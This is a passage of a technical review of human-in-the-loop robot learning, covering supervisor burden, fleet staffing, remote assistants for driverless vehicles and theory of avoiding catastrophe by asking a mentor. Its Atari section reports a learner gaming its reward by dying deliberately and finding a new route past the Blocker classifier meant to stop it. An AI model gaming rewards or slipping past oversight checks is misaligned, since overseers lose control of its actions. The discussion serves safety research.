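| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% | 49.0% | 30.5% |

The average somewhat overstates the system's performance, because Zhao and colleagues scored only the final, delicate phase of the charger and cloth tasks, and one of the four tasks is a simulation. RLT had no public code, so they wrote their own version, which reached 96.7 per cent on the charger with about three times as much practice. The snack packet gives the clearest evidence for BEE, because the trial covered the whole task and the VLA's success rate began at zero. On that task, replacing the separate weights for each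 dimension with a single overall limit made the policy much worse, and so did training it directly on the raw corrections.

### Do fewer interventions mean independence?

During HIL-SERL training, the share of steps under human control fell to zero, while with HG-DAgger it did not fall consistently. Trials after training confirmed that the HIL-SERL policies could work without human help, at least in the conditions they had trained in.

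Without such trials, the intervention rate can mislead. When Zhao and colleagues also ran DAgger on the charger task, a person controlled the robot for only 7.8 per cent of the steps, but the policy's success rate fell from 90 to 63.3 per cent. On the cloth task, BEE needed a person for 65.3 per cent of the steps and then succeeded in 90 per cent of trials. Zhao and colleagues warn against comparing the rates directly across methods, but the two cases show that a low rate does not guarantee a capable robot. A rate can also be low because people cannot intervene. Amin and colleagues collected no corrections for T-shirts because these became hard to give as the robot approached the operator's own speed. Supervisors may also miss more failures as they lose vigilance. *ReF-HIL* (2026) avoids the problem in its ablation tests by evaluating the final policies separately, with nobody intervening.

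The range of test conditions also matters. HIL-SERL's policies faced varied starting positions, but in the furniture-assembly test the grasp varied by only a centimetre in each direction, and scripted movements joined the separately trained stages. Luo and colleagues moved the motherboard during an insertion and forced the grippers open during other tasks, and the policies adjusted or grasped again. They present these as examples, without success rates, and state that they did not randomise conditions extensively or test in unstructured surroundings. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) similarly criticises human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning methods in general for not explicitly addressing changes in what the cameras see.

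Task length is another limit. HIL-SERL's policies averaged under 14 seconds per attempt on every task that Luo and colleagues timed. When Zhao and colleagues ran the method on the snack and bowl tasks, which take up to a minute, the operator had to control the robot more than 90 per cent of the time and the policies never succeeded. They attribute this to training a policy from scratch in at most 90 attempts, so the result is evidence about how much training the method needs more than about what it could eventually learn.

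The broadest evidence that robots can work independently comes from π∗0.6, which folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Before it began practicing, it had trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. In the measured trials, it still failed on more than 10% of button-up shirts.

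## The cost of human help and how many robots one person can support

A robot that asks for help interrupts someone. The person has to leave other work, find out what has gone wrong and take the controls, then return to the other work afterwards. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque and colleagues express this cost as

B = C · (L + I),

where B is the supervisor burden, C is the number of times control passes to the person, L is the delay of switching to the robot and back again, and I is the average number of actions the person takes in each intervention. The delay is measured in time steps, and each action takes one step.

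Suppose the delay L for each intervention is 30 steps. Ten interventions of 2 actions take 10 × (30 + 2) = 320 steps, while two interventions of 10 actions take 2 × (30 + 10) = 80. The person performs 20 actions in both cases, so without the delay both would take 20 steps. The example comes from Hoque and colleagues' paper on LazyDAgger, a method that makes interventions fewer and longer.

The same formula can compare the methods on the ring-and-peg task, using the training figures without the initial demonstrations. SafeDAgger interrupted the person 334 times for a total of 1,540 actions, and ThriftyDAgger 84 times for 4,153. SafeDAgger has the lower burden with no delay, and the two are equal when L is about 10 steps. At L = 30, the burden is 11,560 steps for SafeDAgger, 6,673 for ThriftyDAgger and only 3,456 for LazyDAgger, but LazyDAgger's trained policy succeeded much less often than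 ThriftyDAgger's.

The formula also leaves out the time a supervisor spends watching the robot. HG-DAgger's supervisor had to watch all 10,000 training steps, however few of them needed a correction. Counting that time, ThriftyDAgger takes less of the supervisor's time only while L is below about 70 steps, which is a little over two minutes at the roughly two seconds per keyboard action that people took in the user study below. A supervisor who only has to switch screens is far below this limit, but one who has to cross a warehouse each time might do better to stay beside the robot.

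### One person and three robots

Hoque and colleagues tested the effect of interruptions on ten people aged 18 to 37, some of whom had no experience with robots. Each person supervised three simulated robots threading rings over pegs, under each of four methods in random order. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching memory game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help, and they helped waiting robots in the order the requests arrived. With HG-DAgger, they played no game and instead watched all three robots and decided when to step in. Each session lasted 350 steps.

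| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Rings threaded | Pairs found in the game | Seconds spent controlling robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | no game | 533 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 448 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 415 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 365 |

The robots threaded 80 per cent more rings with ThriftyDAgger than with HG-DAgger, even though participants using HG-DAgger had no other task. Participants found it hard to keep track of three robots, and they rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger as more demanding and frustrating than the other two methods. SafeDAgger's frequent requests for help kept them from making progress in the game, and they felt that the robots asked repeatedly in very similar situations.

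The differences are large for a study of ten people, but the study made supervision easy in several ways. The robots were simulated, so a slow response could not break anything. Sessions lasted 10 to 13 minutes, too short for the loss of attention that affects people who supervise for hours. One of the researchers also ran the sessions. HG-DAgger's participants had no game to play, so the study did not measure how much human gating would have reduced their other work.

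The timings give a rough idea of how many robots one person could support. With ThriftyDAgger, participants supervising three robots spent 365 of about 626 seconds (58 per cent) controlling one of them. If each robot needs the same amount of help, five robots would take up about 97 per cent of a person's time, leaving almost none for the memory game or for overlapping requests. Even with three robots, each one stood idle for about 26 of the 350 steps. These robots had learned from only 30 demonstrations, and a better policy would need less help.

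### Sharing people among a hundred robots

When several supervisors share many robots, they also need a way to decide who helps which robot. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies a fleet in which every robot runs the same policy and learns from every correction. A person can either control a robot for a while or reset it after a fault it cannot recover from, such as a fall. At each time step, a computer assigns people to robots.

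1. It gives every robot a priority score.
2. Anyone in the middle of a reset stays with that robot. So does anyone who has not yet controlled a robot for a set minimum time, which prevents rapid switching.
3. After that, a person stays with a robot whose priority is still high, and otherwise moves to the robot with the highest score that nobody is helping.
4. A robot with a score of 0 gets no help, even if someone is free.

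The researchers' preferred scoring rule, C.U.R., gives priority to robots that need a reset, then those whose policy is most uncertain, then those most likely to have a fault soon. It ignores resets for an initial period, because a weak policy would soon fail again after one. During that time, people are more useful controlling a few robots and generating training data.

To compare scoring rules, Hoque and colleagues define the return on human effort as the average over many runs of

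(M/N) · (total reward) / (1 + total human time),

where M is the number of people and N the number of robots. The reward is 1 for each completed task, human time counts only the steps in which someone is helping a robot, in hundreds, and the added 1 avoids division by zero. Suppose 100 robots complete 700 tasks while ten people spend 50,000 steps helping them. The return is 0.1 × 700/501, or about 0.14. Apart from the added 1, this is the number of tasks per robot divided by the helping time per person.

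The measure can mislead anyone deciding how many people to hire. If an employer pays 20 people instead of 10 to give the same 50,000 steps of help in total, and the robots complete the same 700 tasks, the return doubles. The measure also leaves out the time people spend waiting for requests.

The main experiments used 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors, with trained policies in place of people. The robots walked on two legs, walked on four, or turned a cube in a robot hand. Over 10,000 steps, C.U.R. completed the most tasks and had the highest return on all three, up to 8.8 times that of the other rules. The robots' policies then ran for another 10,000 steps with resets as the only help. On two legs, C.U.R.'s policy completed 771 attempts, compared with 746 for a policy trained with random assignment and a similar amount of help. On the cube task, random assignment did better, with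 7,360 successes to 6,033. A good scoring rule made the fleet more productive during training but did not always produce a better policy.

Learning had a much larger effect. Without any corrections, the two-legged robots needed 11,925 resets in 10,000 steps. At five steps per reset, that is full-time work for six people. After training with C.U.R., they needed 289 resets, about a seventh of one person's time. The number of robots one person can support therefore depends mostly on how well the robots work, and it changes as they learn.

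The researchers also varied the number of supervisors from 1 to 50. One person could not keep up, because robots failed faster than one person could reset them. The number of completed tasks barely changed between 25 and 50 supervisors, and ten gave the highest return in both walking tasks. Since the measure favours larger teams, the higher return with ten is good evidence that the extra help was mostly unnecessary.

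One person per ten robots isn't a reliable staffing rule, though, because the model assumes that people can switch between robots with no delay. The minimum intervention in these experiments was five steps. With the 30-step delay from the earlier example, an intervention of that length would take up 35 steps of a person's time.

C.U.R. also did better in a physical test in which two people pushed blocks by remotely controlling four robot arms, but only by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suspect that uncertainty showed less reliably when a robot needed help, because real people may choose arbitrarily between two equally good pushes. The policy then becomes uncertain which to make, although it needs no help with either.

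### Asking for a smaller kind of help

The methods so far hand the whole robot to a person. Sometimes a single button press would be enough, for example when the robot cannot tell which of two bins to use. Hagenow and Shah (2025), in *REALM*, let the robot choose among four options:

- no help
- a choice between a few paths
- a correction, in which the person adjusts one aspect of the movement, such as rotation, and the robot does the rest
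- full control by the person

The computer samples 50 possible movements from a diffusion policy and estimates how uncertain the robot would still be after each kind of help. For a choice between two paths, it sorts the samples into two groups and measures the spread inside each. Choosing a path removes almost all of the uncertainty if the samples form two tight bundles, but little if they are scattered. For a correction, the computer assumes that the person controls the direction in which the samples vary most. For full control, the only remaining uncertainty is the person's own imprecision.

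The value of each kind of help is then

λ · (h_max − h)/(h_max − h_min),

where h is the remaining uncertainty, measured as entropy and averaged over the next few steps, h_max and h_min are its largest and smallest possible values, and λ is a penalty factor that shrinks as the help requires more effort. In their robot experiment, Hagenow and Shah set λ to 1 for no help, 0.954 for a choice, 0.885 for a correction and 0.862 for full control.

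Suppose h can range from −2 to 2 (this kind of entropy can be negative), and the robot has to choose a bin.

| Kind of help | Remaining uncertainty | Share of the range removed | λ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Choice between two paths | −1.8 | 0.95 | 0.954 | 0.906 |
| Correction | −0.5 | 0.625 | 0.885 | 0.553 |
| Full control | −2 | 1 | 0.862 | 0.862 |

The robot asks for a choice. Full control would reduce uncertainty further, but not by enough to justify the effort. If the robot were nearly certain at the start, with h at −1.9, the value of no help would be 0.975, higher than any kind of help could reach, so the robot would continue alone.

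Ten people tried REALM on a physical robot that picked up a key-shaped part, fitted it into a holder and dropped it into a red or blue bin. The robot had no camera, so only the person could see where the part was, how the holder was turned and which bin to use. Compared with a system that always asked for full control, REALM needed significantly less time and less input, and seven of the ten people preferred it. Those who preferred full control liked having a single mode and more influence over the robot.

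The input measure favours REALM because it counts a choice as one unit and each step of full control as five, however long the person takes to decide. The time saved does not depend on that count. But Hagenow and Shah tuned the penalties by hand for this task and built the uncertainty into the training data, so the test doesn't show how well the method would identify the right kind of help elsewhere.

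REALM reduces I, the length of the help in the burden formula, but a remote supervisor still has to switch to the robot and back. With a delay of 30 steps, replacing ten steps of control with one button press cuts the burden of a request from 40 steps to 31. The proportional reduction is much larger for someone already at the screen.

### Remote assistants for driverless vehicles

Companies that run driverless vehicles employ remote assistants. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven of these companies about them. Markey's office (2026) says the letter contained 14 questions, including how often people intervene and how long a connection takes.

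Most of the companies that replied stress that assistants give advice and do not drive. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, wrote that a truck follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, similarly wrote that its car sends a question when a situation is ambiguous, keeps driving or waiting while an assistant considers it, and can reject the answer. One car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

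Waymo also has a tool that lets a specially trained assistant prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

Tesla allows more. According to its reply, assistants can change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it themselves. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and the software limits them to 10 miles per hour. Tesla says this lets an assistant move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Remote driving depends much more on the connection than advice does. The robotaxi developer Nuro reports a delay of a "few hundred milliseconds" for its own system. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a car travelling at 10 miles per hour moves about 1.3 metres before the operator sees where it was. The operator also has to stay with the car for the whole manoeuvre,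 while an adviser can answer and move on to the next request.

This difference helps explain how a small staff can serve a large fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), published at the end of March, gives the same figures. Assistants wait in a pool for requests instead of each watching a particular car, which would be impossible at that ratio.

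Waymo doesn't publish the number of requests, but the staffing sets an upper limit. If each request takes one minute, 70 people can handle 70 × 60 = 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per car. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, about 24,000 an hour on average, so the staff could answer one request every 5.7 miles. Waymo says that advice arrives within seconds on average, which suggests that simple questions take less than a minute, though collisions and contact with the police take much longer. The real limit is also lower than this calculation gives, because people who are always busy have no spare time when several requests arrive together.

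### When many cars ask at once

In December 2025 a blackout in San Francisco caused exactly this problem. Requests from Waymo's cars arrived together and overwhelmed the staff.

Hourly capacity doesn't show whether assistants can handle such an event. Suppose 700 cars each send a one-minute request within an hour. If the requests are spread evenly, they use a sixth of the capacity of 70 assistants. If they all arrive at the same moment, the last car waits ten minutes, even if every assistant is free and qualified to answer. If the cars ask again at the next junction, the queue may not clear until the power returns.

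Fleet-DAgger models robots as independent of one another, and staffing for average demand relies on a similar assumption. But self-driving cars in one city share streets, a power supply and software, so a situation that makes one car uncertain is likely to affect many. Staffing for the worst hour would be expensive, since most of those people would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. The alternative is to build cars that can wait safely for help or manage without it. Stopping may protect a car's passengers, but a car stopped at a junction blocks the traffic behind it, so the safest action for one car can be a poor one when many cars take it at once.

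### What a low intervention rate means

Axios reported that none of the seven companies told Markey how often their assistants step in. The bus and shuttle operator May Mobility called its figures confidential and argued that they could be misleading because companies have no standard way of counting. Waymo wrote that its cars need less help per mile than they used to, but that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well they drive.

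This argument has some merit. Waymo's cars sometimes ask for help even when they could confidently proceed, and the company says the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers. The numbers of requests, answers and answers that changed what the car did could therefore be very different. Markey asked for the proportion of sessions in which a person's input altered the driving plan, which is more informative than the raw count. Waymo did not provide that figure in its reply either.

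Proportions can also mislead because they don't show whether the total has changed. Motional, another robotaxi developer, wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 but now account for about 6 per cent, because its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding things. If there were 100 interactions in 2022, 10 concerned something else. If those stayed at 10, the total has fallen to about 11. If the total is still 100, the other interactions have risen from 10 to 94.

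Disengagement counts, the older measure, record how often the automated system stops driving, either because it detects a fault or because a person takes over. Developers often divide the miles driven by this number, and a high result can make a car that needs frequent help look reliable. A car that asks for advice a hundred times and follows it each time may have no disengagements, because the system never stopped driving.

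Senator Markey's office points to an unexplained gap in such figures. Waymo reported 21 disengagements over more than 600,000 miles in 2020, or about one every 29,000 miles. In 2021, an anonymous former remote operator reportedly said he had to disengage the system and intervene around 30 times a day. The two figures may count different events, but outsiders can't tell whether they do. The operator's single unverified account is weak evidence that Waymo's count was wrong.

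Even an accurate count of interventions doesn't show how often a robot needed help but didn't ask for it. Suppose two robots each attempt 1,000 tasks and ask for help in 20, an intervention rate of 2 per cent. Without help, the first would have failed in only those 20, so it completes every task. The second would have failed in 100, but it asks for help in only 20 of them and fails in the other 80.

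A change in the rate over time is just as ambiguous. It can fall because the policy has improved, someone has raised the threshold for asking, or the robot has become confident when it is wrong. It can rise because the robot has moved to a city where driving is harder. The rate also doesn't measure whether the answers were correct. When a Waymo car in Austin asked about a school bus and received the wrong answer, the exchange would have counted as one completed request.

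To tell the two robots apart, someone has to check the attempts in which nobody helped. In a laboratory, this means running the policy alone and counting failures. A robotaxi company could review a random sample of recorded drives in which the car didn't ask for help and look for moments when it should have. Reviewers could find the second robot's problem quickly, since about one in twelve of its unassisted attempts failed (80 of 980). Finding failures that occur once in a million miles would take far more reviewing, which is also human work, though the burden formula doesn't include it.

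## Avoiding irreparable mistakes while learning

Testing a robot without human help, or searching recordings of its drives for moments when it should have asked for help, reveals failures only after they happen. This is acceptable when a robot drops a ring, because someone can pick it up and the robot can try again, but not when a car hits a pedestrian.

With reinforcement learning, a robot finds out that an action is bad by taking it, or a similar one, and receiving a low reward. If it learns only in this way, it must cause a disaster before it can learn to avoid one. The central safety argument for keeping a person in the control loop while a robot learns is that the person may already know which actions are disastrous, so the robot doesn't have to try them.

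### The Heaven or Hell problem

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces the argument to its simplest case. A learner must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state called Heaven, where the reward is high forever, and the other to a state called Hell, where it is low forever.

In one possible world, action 1 leads permanently to Heaven and action 2 to Hell. In another, the actions are swapped. A learner that picks action 1 with probability p goes to Hell with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second, so the probability is at least a half in one of them. If each step gives a reward of 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and the task lasts T steps, the learner loses at least (T − 1)/2 on average in that world. No algorithm can avoid this, because the learner can find out which world it is in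 only after it has chosen.

Theorists measure such losses as regret, which is the mentor's total reward minus the learner's. The mentor is a person the learner may ask what to do. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the regret is T − 1. A learning algorithm counts as successful if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

Most learning theory avoids the problem of irreparable mistakes by assuming that the learner can recover from any error, either because someone resets the environment after each attempt or because the learner can always return to its earlier state. Other work compares the learner with the best that anyone could do from its current state. By that measure, a learner stuck where every action is equally bad is performing perfectly. Plaut and colleagues consider this measure unsuitable when the stakes are high,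 because a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

### Blocking catastrophic actions in Atari games

The most direct way to avoid irreparable mistakes is to have a person block bad actions before they happen. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this in three Atari games.

1. The game runs slowly while a person watches every frame and sees the action that the learner proposes.
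2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person blocks it and substitutes a safe one, and the learner receives a penalty.
3. The computer records every state and proposed action, and whether the person blocked it.
4. After about four and a half hours, the computer trains a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The researchers set its threshold low enough to catch every catastrophe if possible, even if it also blocks some harmless actions.
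5. The Blocker replaces the person, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Losing a game of Pong harms nobody, so the study defined certain events as catastrophic. Without oversight, the learners caused more than ten thousand of these events in each game.

| Game | Declared catastrophe | Result with the person and then the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes, and the learner mastered the game |
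| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes, and the learner played well |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Saunders and colleagues also trained learners that received the penalty but were never blocked. These caused far fewer catastrophes than learners without oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any game. In Pong, the reason was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old lessons as it trains on new experience. Even after the learner had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. It stopped attempting such actions only when the researchers switched off both the learning and the randomness in its choices. A robot that keeps learning can therefore repeat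 a disaster it has already caused, so it needs a guard for as long as it learns.

In the game Road Runner, a learner can earn extra points by dying at a precise moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The Blocker, which had probably seen nothing like this in training, let it die, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. Two of the researchers had done the overseeing themselves, and they made these mistakes even though the danger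 in the game is easy to see.

The catastrophes were also easy to prevent, because a single action just before each one was enough. Losing a point in Pong is often harder to prevent, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier. A person must understand the game well enough to foresee that error's consequences and block it.

#### The human time

Saunders and colleagues estimate the person's time as

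C = t · ρ · N,

where t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

The figure was low because a beginner often tries catastrophic actions. Once the learner had mostly stopped, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the learner had been this careful from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. The researchers estimated at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player can walk off ledges in many different rooms.

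This is a problem for current robots, which usually start from demonstrations and are closer to the careful learner than to the beginner. The better the robot is at the start, the longer a person must watch safe behaviour to record each dangerous example, and people are bad at long, uneventful watching. Saunders and colleagues suggest having the learner seek out catastrophes early, perhaps in a simulator, to collect the Blocker's examples faster.

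### Calling a person when the robot is stuck

A robot that knocks a mug off the table cannot continue until a person puts the mug back. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, call a state irreversible if the robot cannot get out of it alone. With their algorithm, PAINT, the robot learns to avoid such states and to call for help when it enters one, so nobody has to watch it.

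A classifier estimates the probability that the current state is reversible, and the robot requests a reset when the estimate falls below 0.5. The person puts everything back and labels the steps since the last reset as reversible or irreversible. They don't have to check each step, because every state after the first irreversible one is irreversible too. Suppose a mug fell off the table at some point in 1,000 steps. The person looks at step 500 and, if the mug is still on the table, at step 750. By halving the remaining range each time, they can find the step at which it fell in about ten checks, or about 15 for 25,000 steps.

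PAINT then trains the value function as if the robot, once stuck, received a reward slightly below the task's minimum at every step. Actions that lead to irreversible states therefore get lower values than actions that don't, and the policy learns to avoid them.

In simulation, PAINT needed 80 resets to learn to move a mug to a goal and 124 to learn to insert a peg, or roughly one for every 25,000 steps. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. Requests for resets became rarer as training went on. A person also had to supply about 1,000 labels for the mug and 2,100 for the peg. A simulated cheetah, which got stuck whenever it flipped onto its back, needed about 750 resets.

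PAINT reduces how much a person has to watch the robot, but the irreversible states it handles are ones that a person can repair. Its classifier learns from states the robot has already entered, so it cannot prevent the first mistake, such as knocking over a mug, and the robot calls for help only once the classifier indicates that it is stuck. If a new kind of irreversible state first appears late in training, the classifier may label it reversible, and the robot may continue for a long time before calling for help. In a maze task, the robot learned faster if it moved at random once it was classified as stuck, because it then encountered more kinds of irreversible state. But a physical robot that has just knocked something over should probably keep still. Xie and colleagues left tests on real robots to future work.

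### Why a few questions are not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider irreparable harm. At each step the learner either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance of avoiding it throughout the task is the product of these chances, so a thousand actions that are each 99.9 per cent safe have only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The learner never observes these chances, so the mentor's answers are its only information about which actions are safe. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the task minus the learner's.

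The first theorem shows that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the worst-case regret approaches 1 as the task gets longer. In that worst case, the mentor is certain to finish without an irreparable mistake, while the learner almost certainly makes one.

The proof represents each situation as a number from 0 to 1 and divides that range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a tiny risk. Knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the next, so the learner can only guess in sections where it hasn't asked for help.

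Suppose a task has a million steps divided into 100,000 sections, and the learner asks 10,000 questions. At least 90 per cent of the sections contain no question, so the learner chooses wrongly about 450,000 times. The construction allows an average risk of 1 in 400,000 for each wrong choice, which gives the learner a 32 per cent chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake. With 100 million steps, a million sections and 100,000 questions, the chance is about 1 in 77,000.

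The mentor's rule in this construction has a separate decision for every section, so nobody could learn it from a few examples. Plaut and colleagues then prove that learning becomes possible if the rule comes from a known class that a learner could master in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. One such class is "lift the ring if its tilt exceeds some angle, otherwise lower it", where only the angle is unknown. The technical condition is a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which every possible pattern of answers matches some rule in the class. The tilt rules have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule lifts at 2 degrees and lowers at 5.

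The theorem also requires the situations to be spread out to some degree, because an opponent who always picked a tilt very close to the unknown angle could make the learner err repeatedly. Without that requirement, the theorem needs a stricter condition on the class, a finite Littlestone dimension, which the tilt rules don't meet. Under either pair of conditions, both the regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help go to zero as the task gets longer.

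### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

The learner in that theorem follows the same rule as the one in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*. A default algorithm, which would learn well if no mistake were catastrophic, first proposes an action for the current state.

1. The computer searches the states in which unfamiliarity made the learner ask, and finds the nearest one where the mentor's answer was the proposed action.
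2. If that state is further away than a threshold ε, the learner asks, performs the mentor's action and stores the state with the answer.
3. Otherwise it performs the proposed action.
4. At random moments it also asks in familiar states, so that the default algorithm keeps improving.

Suppose the state is just the ring's tilt, ε is 1 degree, and the default algorithm proposes lowering the ring at a tilt of 4 degrees. If the nearest stored case in which the mentor lowered the ring was at 2 degrees, the robot asks the mentor, because the difference is greater than ε. A stored case at 4.5 degrees is closer, but the mentor's answer there was "lift", so it is no evidence that lowering is safe.

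The rule relies on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Taking the mentor's action for a nearby state s′ when in state s adds at most L·‖s − s′‖ to the risk, compared with taking the mentor's action for s. Here L is a constant and ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states. With L = 0.001 per degree, copying the mentor's action from a tilt one degree away adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

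This often fails if one measures distance naively. A cup one millimetre inside the edge of a table and a cup one millimetre beyond it are almost in the same place, but letting go is safe only for the first. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray whose risk jumps at 3 millimetres, and argue that a good description would place spots on either side of that threshold far apart. The learner doesn't need that description or L, but it does need a perfect measure of how far each new state is from the stored ones. The novelty scores used on real robots only approximate this measure, and they can be low just before a failure.

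#### From avoiding disaster to earning reward

A learner that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues proves that a learner can also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor, even when the environment never resets and some moves can't be undone. They split the regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would have reached and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the learner does reach. An algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe keeps both small.

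The size of the bound follows from three steps. This example uses a million time steps and a state described by one number (n = 1), and leaves out constants and logarithms.

- The default algorithm asks at random on about 3 per cent of steps, or 32,000 times, and disagrees with the mentor about 32 times.
- The threshold ε is 0.001, so each disagreement adds at most about 0.001 to the risk, or 0.032 in total.
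- A catastrophe can cost at most the reward of the whole task, so the regret is at most about 0.032 × 1,000,000, or 32,000.

For states described by n numbers, the regret over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), and the bound on the number of questions has the same exponent but different constants. In the 2024 paper, the regret shrinks slightly faster, as T to the power −1/(2n + 1), but the bound on questions has the larger exponent (4n + 1)/(4n + 2).

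| Numbers describing the state (n) | Exponent in the later paper | Regret and questions in a million steps, later paper | Questions in a million steps, 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 178,000 | 373,000 |
| 6 | 13/14 | 373,000 | 588,000 |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 720,000 |

Six numbers specify the position and orientation of one rigid object, such as the ring. The camera images that real policies use contain far more numbers, although a good summary might be short. The bound weakens as n grows because the stored cases must cover the whole state space, and the number of cases needed grows exponentially with n.

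These are upper limits, and a learner might do better than its regret bound. The number of questions has less room to fall, because with the theorem's settings the random questions of step 4 alone average 534,000 in a million steps at n = 10, and the learner also asks about anything unfamiliar. To bring the random questions down to 1 per cent of steps, the task would have to last 100 million steps at n = 1 and 10⁴⁴ at n = 10. The regret figures also omit a factor of the logarithm of T, which is about 14 here. With that factor included and the other constants set to 1, the bound for n = 10 exceeds the total reward available and so guarantees nothing.

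Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest giving the learner a set of recorded examples at the start, as behaviour cloning does, so that it does not have to query the mentor about every region of the space. They also point out that earlier work on learners that can recover from every error reached the same exponent. Irreversibility therefore does not explain the poor scaling, since a mentor can make up for the missing resets without making the exponent worse.

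### Planning for the worst plausible case

Unlike the distance rule, which only compares states, the agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) considers what might happen next. It keeps many possible models of the world and updates the probability of each from experience. To choose an action, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a set threshold β, then maximises the expected reward under the worst of them.

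Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.32 and 0.08, and β is 0.95, so all three count. Pressing the ring down hard earns 0.9 under the first two and 0 under the third, in which the peg snaps. Lifting the ring earns 0.5 under all three. An agent that maximised the average would press, for an expected reward of 0.83. Cohen and Hutter's agent lifts, because the worst case for lifting is 0.5 and the worst case for pressing is 0. If β were 0.9, the third model would no longer count and their agent would press.

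Such an agent never explores, so it defers to the mentor when the mentor might do much better. At each step it samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, then uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would earn. It hands over control if the mentor's reward exceeds the worst-case estimate of its own reward by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case estimate is zero.

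Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor would from the agent's current situation, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. They also prove a safety theorem. If the agent is pessimistic enough, then with high probability it will never cause an event that has not happened before, and only the mentor could do so. For example, if no peg has ever snapped, the agent probably won't be the first to snap one, even if the designers never thought to forbid it. The theorem covers useful events as well as harmful ones, so the mentor may also have to be the first to do many useful things.

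In *Trial without Error*, the person who blocks actions must recognise every dangerous one, including the early moves of a plan whose danger appears much later. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise such a sequence and still be very unlikely to carry it out, so their agent needs only the mentor's ordinary, safe behaviour.

However, nobody can compute this agent's choices in a realistic world, and the theorem gives no rate at which the agent catches up with the mentor. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design and supplies a rate. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the new agent also considers a reward of −L possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it expects little gain from trying anything new and still considers a large loss possible. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected future reward,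 measured on the same scale, falls to −1 or below, and also at random moments that become rarer over time.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that their agent keeps up with the best of its mentors on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, which is 10,000 steps in a million if one ignores the constants. The exponent does not depend on n. Like Cohen and Hutter, they compare the agent with what a mentor would achieve from the agent's current position, so this result would not count a fall into Hell as a failure, but a separate safety theorem covers that case. With a discount of 0.99, the random handovers alone would still leave a mentor in control about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step, and about 26 per cent around the billionth. The underlying ideal agent is also incomputable, so a robot could only approximate it.

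### The mentor on a real robot

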